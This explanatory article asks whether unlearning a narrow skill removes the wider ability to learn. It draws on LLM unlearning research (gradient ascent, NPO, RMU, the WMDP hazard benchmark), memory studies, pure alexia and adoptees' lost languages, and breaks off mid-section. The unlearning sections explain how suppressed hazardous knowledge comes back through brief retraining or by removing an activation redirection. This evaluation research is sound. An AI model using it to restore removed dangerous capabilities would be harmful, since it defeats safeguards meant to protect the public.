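# Does unlearning a narrow skill remove the general capacity that acquired it?

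## What it means to remove a skill but keep the ability to learn it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen skill or piece of knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Developers use it when a model has learned private records, copyrighted text or material that could help someone make a weapon. People also lose skills, usually through disuse. An adult may not understand a word of the language they spoke at age four. In both cases, the loss of a skill doesn't show whether the learner also lost some of the ability used to acquire it.

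A language model that has lost one subject can generally still learn new ones and relearn the lost one, because learning draws on representations the subject shares with everything else and on a training procedure that is separate from the model. Many unlearning methods, however, hide the skill rather than remove it, so a little training restores it, much sooner than a model that never had the skill could learn it. Crude methods can damage a model so broadly that it may also lose some of its ability to learn. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much training it takes to recover the skill and comparing that amount with appropriate baselines.

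### Skill and capacity

A narrow skill is competence at one bounded task or subject, such as getting out of check in chess or reading Korean. General capacity is what lets a learner learn new skills. In a language model, it has three parts located in different places.

A model's ability to learn depends partly on the training procedure, gradient descent. This procedure calculates how the model's prediction error would change if each weight (each of the numbers that training adjusts) moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. A developer runs it on the model as a separate program, so the weights do not contain it. They do contain the model's representations, which are features that earlier training built up and that many tasks share, such as grammar or the idea of a quantity. The weights also let the model use information in the prompt,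 so it can follow a rule or apply a fact it has just read without any change to the weights.

Unlearning changes a network's weights, which can alter its representations and how it uses the prompt. It does not change gradient descent, which anyone who holds the weights can run again. Part of the question is therefore trivial for neural networks, because the learning rule survives any unlearning. The open part is how well the rule works from the weights that unlearning leaves behind. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, cite earlier evidence that extended training on a sequence of tasks can reduce a network's ability to learn, so the same procedure can achieve less from one set of weights than from another. The use of the prompt matters for a more practical reason, because a model that has lost a subject but still reads well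 can work from a textbook chapter that someone pastes in.

A skill and the capacity to learn it cannot always be separated cleanly, because the material that taught the skill may have taught other things too. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) strictly defines unlearning as approximate equivalence to retraining on everything except the forget set, the examples of what the model should lose. If those examples also helped to build some wider ability, then a properly unlearned model must lose that ability to the extent that the retrained model lacks it, and a method that preserves it counts as suppression or editing. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, use a looser definition in which the forget set only illustrates an unwanted capability and need not be part of the training data. This definition fits skills better, since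 nobody can list every sentence that taught a model to multiply. Under both definitions, the unlearned model should be compared with a never-taught control, a comparable model trained on everything except the skill, which some papers call the oracle. It is fair to expect the unlearned model to learn as well as this control, which may learn slightly less well than the original.

The control allows workable definitions of suppression and removal. A skill is suppressed if it no longer shows but still makes relearning faster, and removed if it leaves no such advantage. These definitions depend only on how much training relearning takes, not on where in the network a trace might remain.

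### What unlearning methods optimise

Most methods fine-tune the trained model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) describes the general training objective as the sum of two terms. The first pushes the model away from the forget set, the examples of what it should unlearn, and the second protects its performance on the retain set, the examples of what it should keep. The methods differ mainly in the first term.

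**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation y of a text x. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the hope that this roughly "reverts" what the forget set did during training, and so approximates a model that never had it. Because −log p has no upper limit, gradient ascent can keep raising the loss long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a variant that limits this by using the original model as a reference.

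**Gradient difference** adds protection. It minimises

L(retain) − L(forget),

where L is the same prediction loss, so that the loss rises on one set while it falls on the other.

**Maximum entropy** trains the model to give uninformative outputs on the forget set, by pushing it towards giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) the same probability, while training normally on the retain set. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is highest when each of the |V| tokens in the vocabulary has probability 1/|V| (*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, 2026). Yuan, Pang and colleagues proposed this target in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) because nobody can predict what a retrained model would do on the forget set. They examined a stand-in for a retrained model, fine-tuned on facts about invented authors with the forget set left out, and GPT-4o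 judged its answers to 74% of the forget questions to be hallucinations. That finding also shows a gap in the maximum-entropy target, because a model that was never taught the facts guesses, often fluently, rather than spreading probability evenly over the whole vocabulary.

**RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning), as Lee and colleagues describe it, pushes the model's internal activations on forget examples towards a random direction at chosen layers and keeps its activations on retain examples close to their original values, using a squared-error penalty for each. The method comes from the work on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) used a more meaningful direction, the difference between the activations for a prompt describing the model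 as a novice in a field and those for a prompt describing it as an expert.

None of these objectives includes a term for further training. Each constrains only what the model outputs or computes now, so a method can reach its optimum regardless of how much training the model would need to relearn the skill.

### The savings method

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus addressed the same problem in *Memory* (1885) by measuring how long relearning takes. He imagined someone who learns a poem by heart, leaves it alone for half a year, and then can't recall it however hard they try. A recall test would detect no memory of the poem, but the person would relearn it in less time than it first took, and in less time than they would now need for a similar new poem of the same length. The comparison with a new poem is needed because the person may have become better at learning poems in the meantime.

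Ebbinghaus turned this into an experiment with himself as the subject. In most of its 163 double tests he learned eight lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without error, waited for between about 20 minutes and 31 days, and learned them again to the same standard. In the notation of Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure of memory performance*, if the first learning takes time L and the relearning after a delay t takes time Lₜ, then

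savings = (L − Lₜ) / L.

A list that takes half as long to relearn gives savings of 0.5, and one that takes just as long gives 0. Ebbinghaus saved 58% of the work after 19 minutes, about a third after a day and a fifth after a month. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports similar results from one subject who spent 70 hours on the lists.

Murre and Chessa also prove that savings does not depend on how strongly the learner first encoded the material, provided that memory strength grows linearly with study time. Ebbinghaus's data fit that assumption well. Neural networks usually do not learn at a constant rate, so the exact size of a saving in a network is less reliable than its direction and rough magnitude.

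The method also works on language models. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as which element belongs to a made-up name. The model read some names paired with the correct answer, read others equally often but never together with their answer, and learned a wrong answer for the rest. Training on a stream of other facts then made it partly forget what it had learned. When retrained, the model needed about 18% fewer updates for the correctly taught facts than for facts it had never seen, while the wrongly taught facts showed no advantage over those whose name and answer it had only read separately. This suggests that the pairing itself survived, rather than practice with the question format. Because the effect is small (less than one optimiser step out of about four) and the forgetting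 was only partial, the result is evidence that savings can be specific to a single fact, but weak evidence about how large they usually are.

### Three costs

Ebbinghaus could compare an old poem with a new one, but he could not compare either with a poem learned by a blank mind. With neural networks that comparison is available, and it separates general capacity from traces of the skill. Three costs are needed, all for the same skill, up to the same level of performance, in models of the same size:

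- **C0** is the cost of learning the skill from scratch, starting from random weights.
- **C1** is the cost for a generally trained model that nobody ever taught the skill.
- **C2** is the cost for a model that once had the skill and lost it.

The ratio C0/C1 measures general capacity, or how much less training the skill takes for a model that has already learned many other things. The ratio C1/C2 measures what is left of the skill. Ebbinghaus's savings are 1 − C2/C1, since an adult learning a new list already has general training. His savings of one fifth after a month correspond to a C1/C2 of 1.25.

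In an invented example, a model with random weights needs 100 million tokens of text to reach a set score in some subject (C0), a model with general training that was never taught the subject needs 0.5 million (C1), and an unlearned model needs 0.05 million (C2). General training cuts the tokens needed by a factor of 200 (C0/C1), and having once known the subject cuts them by another factor of 10 (C1/C2). Most of the saving therefore comes from general training, since even the never-taught model needs 99.5% fewer tokens than the random one. Without the never-taught model as a control, a researcher would see only that the unlearned model learns the subject 2,000 times faster than the random one, and might attribute the whole factor to hidden knowledge.

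Unlearning can end in three ways, and the costs differ between them. The token counts in the table continue the invented example.

| Outcome | Cost of relearning the lost skill | Cost of learning an unrelated new skill | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill suppressed | C2 well below C1 | Same as for the never-taught control | C2 = 0.05 million |
| Skill removed | C2 about equal to C1, both far below C0 | Same as for the never-taught control | C2 = 0.5 million |
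| Capacity damaged | C2 can rise above C1, towards C0 | Higher than for the never-taught control | C2 = 20 million |

The column for an unrelated skill is there because one method can produce more than one outcome. It might leave a strong trace of the skill, which lowers C2, and also damage the network, which raises C2. The two effects could cancel and leave C2 close to C1, which would look like clean removal. Teaching the unlearned model a skill that is new to both it and the control would expose the damage.

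C1 is also hard to interpret, because a never-taught model has usually picked up part of the skill from related material. C0/C1 therefore mixes a general readiness to learn with a head start on this skill. Marosi and Antal, who measured all three quantities in chess models, separated the two by also teaching an arbitrary rule that was equally hard to learn from scratch. A badly chosen learning rate makes any skill look slow to regain, so Lee and colleagues repeat their relearning tests at several learning rates and report the fastest recovery.

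### Why a low test score cannot decide

Most evaluations of unlearning report none of these quantities, only a score on the forget set, which should fall to chance, and a score on general knowledge, which should stay the same. Chance is 25% on WMDP's four-option questions. The usual test of general knowledge is MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

A model can score near chance on a test of a skill that is entirely intact. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. This is an excellent result by the usual standard, but the method only redirects activations while the model runs. It changes no weights, so removing the redirection restores the original model without any training.

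Near-chance scores can also come from a damaged model. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), gradient ascent and a maximum-entropy method both brought WMDP accuracy close to chance, but they also cut MMLU substantially on the two models tested. Zhou found an extreme case while trying to make taught and untaught facts indistinguishable. One recipe nearly succeeded, but only by raising the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) to about 1,900. The outputs matched because the model had stopped working, and Zhou discarded the recipe. Damage does not guarantee forgetting, either. A baseline method in *The WMDP Benchmark* cut MMLU from 58.5% to 45.2% and a conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00, while accuracy on the biology questions fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%.

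A drop in MMLU score is an indirect sign of damage to the ability to learn. The model displays less general knowledge, but that knowledge may be hidden rather than removed, as may also be true of the forget set, and the ability to learn may be less damaged than the score suggests.

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) evaluated tests of unlearning on models built so that their true state was known in advance. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then put some copies through unlearning with their lower layers frozen, so the facts had to remain in those layers even if the outputs changed. Other models never learned the facts. He measured how well each test distinguished the two groups using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and values near 0 or 1 mean clean separation. Accuracy on the forgotten questions, including reworded ones, scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Tests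 based on the model's internals or on retraining did better, scoring between 0.65 and 1.00. These included a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that tries to read the answer from the model's internal activations, and a relearning test, which trains the model on half of the forgotten people and measures how far accuracy rises on the other half.

The probe and the relearning test both passed this check, but they gave conflicting results on real unlearning methods. On the larger model, after NPO or RMU, probes recovered the cities with accuracies of 0.10 to 0.17, hardly better than the 0.10 for a never-taught model. By that measure, the facts were gone. Yet both unlearned models relearned the facts faster than the never-taught model learned them, and the RMU model was faster even than the model that had never gone through unlearning. The experiment is small, with 48 forgotten people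 and a single never-taught model in the relearning comparison. Still, it is a good reason not to accept low probe accuracy as proof of removal, whereas *The WMDP Benchmark* had inferred removal from its own probe results.

Pushing the score lower does not help either, and may take the model further from one that never learned the fact. A model that never learned where someone was born has no basis for ranking the true city below the others. In Kaleem's smaller model, the never-taught version gave the true answer an average log-probability of −9.0, while the NPO versions gave it −33 and −36. A probability this low is a sign that the model treats the true answer differently from other answers. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found the same pattern in a different set-up, where gradient ascent and NPO removed too much and left the model further from the retrained model than gentler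 methods did.

Even a perfect match with the outputs of a model that never had the skill would not be enough to show that the skill was removed. Lee and colleagues took a model that had a skill and trained it to copy the outputs of one that never did. The two became practically indistinguishable, but the trained model still relearned the skill much faster than the other learned it.

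## Reading: a practised skill that becomes a separate part of the mind

Reading is a useful first case because it is a learned skill that becomes separable from much of the rest of the mind, and neurologists have recorded what remains when it is lost. Becoming fluent takes years of teaching. Practised adults, though, recognise words so quickly and effortlessly that reading resembles seeing more than working through a task. A small injury in one part of the brain can destroy this ability while sparing speech and writing.

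### What counts as a module

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic account of separable mental parts, which he called modules, in 1983. A module does one job largely on its own, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine marks of one. A module handles one kind of input (domain specificity), runs whether or not the person wants it to (mandatory operation), works fast and has its own site in the brain. The person has little conscious access to its inner steps, its outputs are simple, it breaks down in characteristic ways, and it develops at a characteristic pace and order. The ninth mark is informational encapsulation, which means that what the person knows or expects hardly affects the processing. For example, someone who has measured the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. Fodor counted a system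 as a module if it had most of the nine marks to a fair degree.

Fodor was thinking mainly of perception and the parsing of speech, and he expected modules to be largely innate. Reading can't be innate in that way, so if it is a module, it must have formed through learning. People have been reading for only several thousand years, which may be too short a time for a dedicated brain mechanism to evolve, according to Scientific American's *Controversial Theory Linking Reading Ability to Specific Brain Region Gets a Boost*.

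The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that learning can make a skill a separate part of the mind. *Précis of Beyond modularity* (2010) summarises her view that the mind forms modules gradually, through "modularization", rather than starting with them. Karmiloff-Smith (1998) allowed for some innate starting points but described them as "domain-relevant", meaning that they are better suited to some kinds of input than to others and become specialised for one kind only after development and particular experience. Thomas and Brady (2020) describe a similar change across the field, from treating modularity as a sensible way to design a mind towards treating it as a question about how the brain works. Karmiloff-Smith was writing about child development, so showing that practice alone can give a skill the features of a module requires further evidence.

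### How well reading fits

The Stroop effect is the best-known evidence that reading is mandatory. In 1935 the psychologist John Ridley Stroop showed people colour words in mismatched ink, such as the word "red" in blue, and asked them to name the ink. Naming the ink of a hundred words took about 110 seconds, compared with about 63 for a hundred plain coloured squares. When people read the words aloud instead, the mismatch slowed them by only two or three seconds. The participants knew that the words were irrelevant to naming the ink and would have gone faster without reading them, but they read them anyway. People can still override what they read, and they usually name the right colour.

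Fluent adult readers take no longer to read a seven-letter word than a three-letter one, which suggests that they process the letters together rather than one at a time. *The pathophysiology of letter-by-letter reading* (Cohen, Henry and colleagues, 2004) reports that children do not show this pattern before about the age of ten. Cohen (2003) estimates that the underlying perceptual ability takes around five years of instruction to develop.

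The brain site is the visual word form area, which Cohen et al. (2000) described in an early study. It lies in a groove on the underside of the left hemisphere, where the occipital lobe (the main visual region) meets the temporal lobe. Its position varies little between readers, and it responds to letter strings anywhere in view, in capitals or lower case.

Encapsulation is the mark that reading fits least well. Marchive, Angelini and colleagues (2025), in *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia*, recorded from electrodes at the edge of this area in a woman with epilepsy. The signal changed when an animal's name appeared in a stream of city names, so information about meaning was present there. The site may derive meaning itself or receive it from language areas a moment later, but either way it is not a sealed unit that passes on only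 letter shapes. *Beyond modular and non-modular states* treats encapsulation and automaticity as matters of degree that vary with expertise, which suits reading better than a yes-or-no test.

### What practice builds, and how hard it is to reverse

Researchers cannot easily watch reading become automatic in adults who can already read. In *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) studied how people spot certain letters in a rapid stream, a much smaller skill that they could overlearn in the laboratory.

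In each trial of their first experiment, participants were given four consonants to look for. They then saw twenty frames in quick succession, each with two letters, and one of the four targets appeared in half of the trials. The targets always came from one half of the alphabet and the other letters, the distractors, from the other half, so a target letter was never a distractor. The researchers call this consistent mapping. Four people new to the task took part, two with each half of the alphabet as targets.

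Over the first 1,500 trials, with 200-millisecond frames, the participants went from catching just over 50% of the targets to about 90%. For roughly the first 600 trials they reported rehearsing the four letters with effort. After that they only glanced at them. Shiffrin and Schneider interpret this as a shift from controlled search, in which a person deliberately compares letters one at a time, to automatic detection, in which a target draws attention by itself. Adding letters to compare makes controlled search harder but hardly affects automatic detection.

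After 2,100 trials (the last 600 with faster frames), the researchers swapped the two sets, so that the old distractors became the targets. They told the participants, but the hit rate still fell well below its level at the start of training. The participants had originally needed about 900 trials to reach 90%, and they needed about 2,100 after the swap.

If the first training had left no trace, the reversed task should also have taken about 900 trials. The savings formula gives (900 − 2,100)/900, or about −1.3, and a negative value means that past learning got in the way. The result shows that the old skill was still active long after it had stopped being useful, but it doesn't measure savings for that skill, because Shiffrin and Schneider did not retrain people on the original targets. In a further experiment that supported their explanation, people were much worse at detecting a target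 when a letter they had previously learned as a target appeared at the same moment in a position they had been told to ignore. Practice had made the response to that letter mandatory, as Fodor's account requires of a module.

Reversal was even harder after more practice. The participants in the second experiment had already done about 20,000 trials in earlier studies, some always looking for consonants among digits and others for digits among consonants. They all predicted that swapping the roles would make no difference. After the swap, with frames of 60 milliseconds, the share of two-target trials on which they detected both targets fell from about 80% to about 20%, and it barely improved over 12 blocks of 132 trials. The researchers slowed the frames to 120 milliseconds and ran another 18 blocks. Performance was better, but the pattern of errors suggested that participants were deliberately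 searching for any member of the new category. Automatic detection had not noticeably returned after all 30 blocks, or 3,960 trials, although Shiffrin and Schneider expected that it eventually would.

The same people also did a version in which letters or digits changed roles from trial to trial, so that nothing could become automatic. Switching between digits and consonants made almost no difference in that version. Their general ability to search was as good as before, while the overlearned skill had become useless. This is only indirect evidence about general capacity, because searching is not the same as learning. The better evidence is that the participants in the first experiment did learn the reversed task, though slowly.

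These results suggest that an overlearned skill is hard to remove. Neither the participants' intentions nor thousands of trials of contrary practice quickly cleared the old response. A drop in performance was also a poor guide to how much of the old habit remained, because performance was worst when the habit interfered most. The experiments involved very few people and a simple task, but an adult has practised reading for far longer than 20,000 trials. Training therefore seems unlikely to remove an adult's ability to read, and the clear cases of loss come from injury.

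### Losing reading and little else

Pure alexia is the loss of fluent reading after a brain injury in someone who can still speak, understand speech and write. Patients may write a sentence and then be unable to read it back normally. The most severely affected cannot name single letters, but many patients can still identify letters and work out a word letter by letter.

*Direct Intracranial, fMRI, and Lesion Evidence for the Causal Role* (Gaillard et al., 2006) describes the most closely studied case, a 46-year-old man with epilepsy who was tested before and after surgery. Before surgery he read normally, and electrodes in the region detected responses even to words he saw too briefly to notice. Surgeons then removed a small piece of cortex that overlapped with the part responding to words. His reading became markedly impaired, but he still recognised other visual categories normally. Brain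 scans showed that his visual cortex had lost only its word-specific responses.

Epelbaum, Pinel and colleagues (2008) report in *Pure alexia as a disconnection syndrome* that, before the operation, the same man read words normally when they were flashed for a fifth of a second. Six months after it, he made errors on 42% of them. His field of vision was normal, so he could see the words.

They also found that the surgery had probably not destroyed the word form area. The area's main peak lay slightly in front of the removed tissue, and it still became active when he had enough time to spell a word out. Epelbaum and colleagues used a scanning method that traces bundles of nerve fibres. It traced 1,010 fibres between the word form area and the visual cortex before surgery, 334 after two weeks and 25 after six months. The bundle running from the area towards the language regions showed no comparable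 collapse, with counts of 456, 606 and 377. These figures are estimates from a tracing algorithm, not counts of real nerve fibres, and they come from one patient. Still, they suggest that the area survived but lost its visual input.

So it is unclear whether the skill was removed, even though he could no longer read fluently. What the area had learned about letter strings may have remained, with no way for print to reach it. If so, relearning would not reveal the trace either, because practice with print would have to go through the same broken connection. A lack of savings is good evidence of removal only if the training can reach the place where the trace would be.

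In the woman whom Marchive and colleagues studied, the loss was temporary. While a weak current ran between two electrode contacts at the word-sensitive site, her accuracy on single words dropped from 96% to 58%. She told the researchers, "I can read the letters, but I can't make out the word". The current did not affect her ability to write to dictation, name objects, read three-digit numbers or judge whether a spoken item was a real word. Stimulating 11 other sites in the same part of the brain did not impair her word reading. When the current stopped, her word reading came back without retraining. The stimulation had suppressed the skill, but a reading test given only during the stimulation would not have distinguished this from destruction.

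### Reading again by another route

Many people with pure alexia regain some reading by identifying the letters one at a time. Cohen, Henry and colleagues studied this in C.Z., a 19-year-old student who had lost most of her left occipital lobe to tumour surgery. The operation spared the word form area but cut all the fibres bringing visual information to it. C.Z. wrote 36 dictated words correctly and recognised 34 of another 36 when someone spelled them aloud, so she still knew how words were spelled. But she took more than 11 minutes to read a story of about 15 lines, which normal readers finish in 35 seconds on average. Five months later, she took seven minutes to read it.

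Brain scans led Cohen and colleagues to propose that she was using a different route. They suggested that the right hemisphere identifies each letter, with the region that mirrors the word form area playing a central role. The letters then cross one by one to the left hemisphere, which holds them in verbal working memory until it can put the word together. The Paris Brain Institute's *Neural connections to compensate pure alexia* (2016) reports scans of stroke patients that also suggest connections may reorganise.

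C.Z. had recovered her accuracy and read 79 familiar words aloud without a mistake, but at first each extra letter added more than a second to her reading time. A recovered score therefore does not prove that the original skill has come back, just as a low score does not prove that it is gone. C.Z. also kept an ability that ordinary reading tests would have missed. When real words and strings of consonants appeared for a fifth of a second, she could tell which was which 81% of the time, far above chance and with no sign of going letter by letter.

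A child can end up reading much better after similar damage. Cohen, Lehéricy and colleagues (2004), in *Learning to Read without a Left Occipital Lobe*, examined an 11-year-old girl with a disorder of the blood vessels over the left side of her brain. Surgeons had removed most of her left occipital lobe when she was four or five (the paper gives both ages), after she had learned to speak but not yet to read. As with C.Z., the normal site of the word form area was cut off from visual input, and scans showed no response to words there. She still learned to read. At 11 she read a text of about 100 words in 50 seconds without an error, within the lower part of the normal adult range, and made two minor errors on a list of 165 words.

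| Reader | Damage on the left side | Extra time for each letter |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled adults | None | Almost none for short words |
| Gaillard and colleagues' patient, six months after surgery | Small removal beside the word form area | About 100 ms |
| C.Z., six months after surgery | Most of the occipital lobe, after she had learned to read | 1,181 ms |
| C.Z., five months later | The same | 431 ms |
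| The girl, aged 11 | Most of the occipital lobe, before she had learned to read | 17 ms |

The girl's reading was not entirely normal. Her reading time and the time each extra letter added were both 2.3 standard deviations above the average for nine adults, but she was a child and had lost the right half of her field of vision. When she read, the active visual region was in the right hemisphere, almost opposite its usual site in the left. Her speech and the other language parts of reading remained in the left hemisphere.

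Her case shows that a person can learn to read without the brain region where the skill normally ends up. It also fits Karmiloff-Smith's account, since a fixed, ready-made reading module could not have moved to the other hemisphere. C.Z. had practised reading for years before her injury and had a spelling vocabulary to draw on, but she read far more slowly than the girl, who had started from nothing after losing the same region. The likely reason is age, since a younger brain may be better able to use another region. Cohen and colleagues stress that the girl's injury came before she learned to read. Two patients are too few to confirm this explanation, and the girl had had seizures since she was eight months old, so her brain may have begun to reorganise before the operation.

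### Is the area specific to reading?

How much we can learn about narrow skills from these cases depends on what the word form area does. If it serves only reading, losing it removes one skill. But it may do a more general job that reading depends on, in which case the injury removes a wider ability and people notice the loss when they read.

Researchers disagree about what this region does. *The role of left occipitotemporal cortex in reading* proposes that parts of the region match familiar visual patterns to sounds, especially where each piece of the pattern has its own sound, as letters do. On this view, the region is specialised for this matching rather than for words as such. Even researchers who accept that the region recognises words disagree about whether it handles only letter combinations or whole words, and whether it is one area or several. Alex Martin of the US National Institute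 of Mental Health, quoted in Scientific American, suggested that it may perform some visual function that "predisposed it to being co-opted for reading".

The patients provide some evidence that the region is specific to reading. Gaillard and colleagues' patient could still recognise faces, houses and tools, so the region is not needed for recognising objects in general. Marchive and colleagues' patient could still name pictures and read numbers aloud during stimulation, so it is not needed every time a person names something they see. Numbers are a weaker test of the sound-matching proposal, though, because a digit stands for a whole word and its parts have no sounds of their own. She also became slower and less accurate at telling written words from invented ones. That task needs no speaking, but she may have sounded them out silently.

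Co-option seems the most reasonable interpretation of this evidence. It would explain why reading, a recent invention, has such a consistent location in the brain, and why the mirror-image region could take over in a child. The region would then be specialised for reading in a literate adult but not at birth.

### H.M. and the double dissociation

Pure alexia takes away the skill of reading but leaves much of the ability to learn. Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M. during his lifetime, had the opposite pattern. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. H.M. could still talk, read and use most of what he had learned earlier in life. But he could no longer form lasting conscious memories, and forgot new people and events within minutes.

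He could still learn in some ways. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, a task that is awkward for anyone at first. His errors fell over three days of practice, and he kept much of the improvement from one day to the next, though he did not remember having done the task before.

Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases, in which each patient has lost what the other has kept, a double dissociation. The pair is stronger evidence than either case alone, because pure alexia by itself could mean only that reading is more easily damaged than memory. H.M.'s case rules this out, since he could still read after losing the ability to form new memories. So in an adult, fluent reading and the formation of new conscious memories depend on at least partly different brain tissue.

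The double dissociation does not show that the two are independent while someone is learning to read. H.M. learned as a child with his hippocampus intact, and a child who forgot the name of every letter within minutes would presumably struggle. It also does not show that the ability to learn is a single thing, since H.M. lost one kind of learning and kept another. And it does not establish Fodor's kind of module, because damage in two places can have different effects even when the places constantly exchange information.

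An intact ability to learn also doesn't guarantee that a patient can relearn the lost skill. With long practice, people with pure alexia can become quite good at reading letter by letter, but longer words usually still take them longer to read, which shows that they are still using this method. They lack another area in the adult brain that can take over the fast recognition of whole words, and general learning ability does not provide one.

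There is less direct evidence that pure alexia spares learning than the usual description of the condition suggests. Gaillard and colleagues report on their patient's reading and visual recognition, not on how well the patient learned new things. C.Z. is not a clean example either, because her surgery also damaged her left hippocampus. On a standard test of verbal memory, she scored 9 out of 50 immediately and 0 out of 50 after a delay. Over the same period, however, the time she needed for each letter fell by almost two thirds. Some of that improvement may have been recovery from the operation rather than learning, but it resembles H.M.'s progress with the mirror, because her skill improved even though she could recall almost nothing of what she had just heard.

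## A first language forgotten and relearned, in adoptees and in speech models

People with pure alexia lose a skill through injury, but a skill can also fade because the learner stops using it and learns something else. Most children adopted from abroad, for example, master their new language within a year or two. They start forgetting words of their birth language within months, and as adults they report no memory of it. Neural networks that learn one task and then train only on another similarly forget the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In both cases the loss is an unintended effect of later learning, which also determines how much of the first skill remains.

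### Traces in the brain

Adoptees usually do badly on direct tests of their birth language. Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues (2003), in *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults*, tested adults who were born in Korea and grew up in French families. These adoptees did no better on tests of Korean than French people who had never heard it.

Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, looked for a trace of the first language in brain activity. They used Chinese tones, differences in pitch that distinguish words in Chinese but not in French. The sample was 48 girls aged 9 to 17, according to McGill University's *Study has far-reaching implications for unconscious role of infant experiences on adult development*. Some had only ever known French, some spoke French and Chinese, and some had been adopted from China as infants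 and now spoke only French. On average, the adopted girls had joined their new families at 12.8 months and had then gone 12.6 years without Chinese. To tell tones apart, the adopted and bilingual girls used part of the left temporal lobe, while the girls who had only ever known French used the right side. Pierce and colleagues conclude that the adopted girls still processed tones as language.

Early exposure to Chinese may also affect how the brain processes French. Pierce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language*, asked the same three groups to keep track of invented French words. All three were about equally accurate, but brain activity in the adopted children again resembled that of the bilinguals. Both groups had also started French later than the third, so the late start, rather than the early Chinese, could be the cause.

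Researchers can tell whether the trace is useful to a person only when that person tries to relearn the language, because a difference in brain activity does not show this.

### Relearning Korean consonants

Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017), in *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention*, recruited 29 Dutch-speaking adults who were born in Korea and had no conscious knowledge of Korean. About half had left Korea at three to five months old, and the rest at 17 months or later. The control group was 29 Dutch adults who had never learned Korean, matched for age, education and other factors. On a test of ten Korean words that infants know, the adoptees chose the right translation from three options 46% of the time and the controls 48%.

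The training concerned a three-way distinction between consonants. Korean has three sounds that a Dutch listener tends to hear as "t", and the words for daughter, moon and mask differ only in which one they begin with. Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017), in *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, describe 13 training sessions over 10 to 12 days. In each session, participants heard 75 invented words, chose which of the three consonants each began with, and were told the right answer. The tests also included "p" and "k" sounds that follow the same three-way pattern but did not appear in the training. The supporting data from Choi and colleagues give these average scores, where guessing would produce 33%:

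| Group and consonants | Before training | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoptees, trained "t" sounds | 38.5% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| Controls, trained "t" sounds | 38.3% | 43.7% | 49.7% |
| Adoptees, untrained "k" sounds | 39.1% | 46.7% | 49.8% |
| Controls, untrained "k" sounds | 37.2% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| Adoptees, untrained "p" sounds | 39.9% | 45.6% | 49.5% |
| Controls, untrained "p" sounds | 39.6% | 41.2% | 46.2% |

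The two groups started with similar scores on the trained sounds. By the midway test, the adoptees had gained 12 percentage points and the controls 5. The controls then narrowed the gap, and both groups finished far below native Koreans, who averaged 96%. The adoptees' advantage in relearning was modest and was largest near the start. This may explain why an earlier study discussed by Choi and colleagues found no advantage in perceiving Korean sounds among adoptees who had already studied the language for about two years.

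The adoptees' advantage was specific to their birth language, rather than a general gain in learning speech sounds from having switched languages in childhood. Choi, Broersma and Cutler taught the same participants a Japanese distinction between long and short sounds, which was new to everyone (*Phonetic learning is not enhanced by sequential exposure to more than one language*, 2018). Both groups improved and did not differ significantly on any test. The result also suggests that losing Korean had not harmed the adoptees' ability to learn new sounds.

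The people who left Korea before they were six months old showed as large an advantage as those who left later. But the early group was on average six years younger when tested, and younger participants did better on the task, so the age difference could hide a benefit from longer exposure. Still, hearing a language for a few months, before a child can speak it, seems to be enough to leave a trace that lasts about 28 years.

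Adoptees appear to retain mostly the sounds of a forgotten first language. In *Evidence for preserved phonetic sensitivity to lexical tones in Chinese international adoptees*, Chang, Perrachione and Lim found that nine adults adopted from China into the United States told tones apart better than other English speakers but worse than native Mandarin speakers. The adoptees had no clear advantage in recognising Chinese sentences or in automatically processing the meaning of Chinese words. The study is weak evidence by itself, because the group was tiny and six of the nine had some later contact with Mandarin.

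### Speech models that switch languages

A common explanation for such traces is a critical period, an early stage when the brain is unusually changeable and what it learns tends to stay. Studies of adoptees cannot easily test this, because every adoptee who lost a language early also had a young brain at the time. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) therefore recreated the switch between languages in neural networks, which do not mature.

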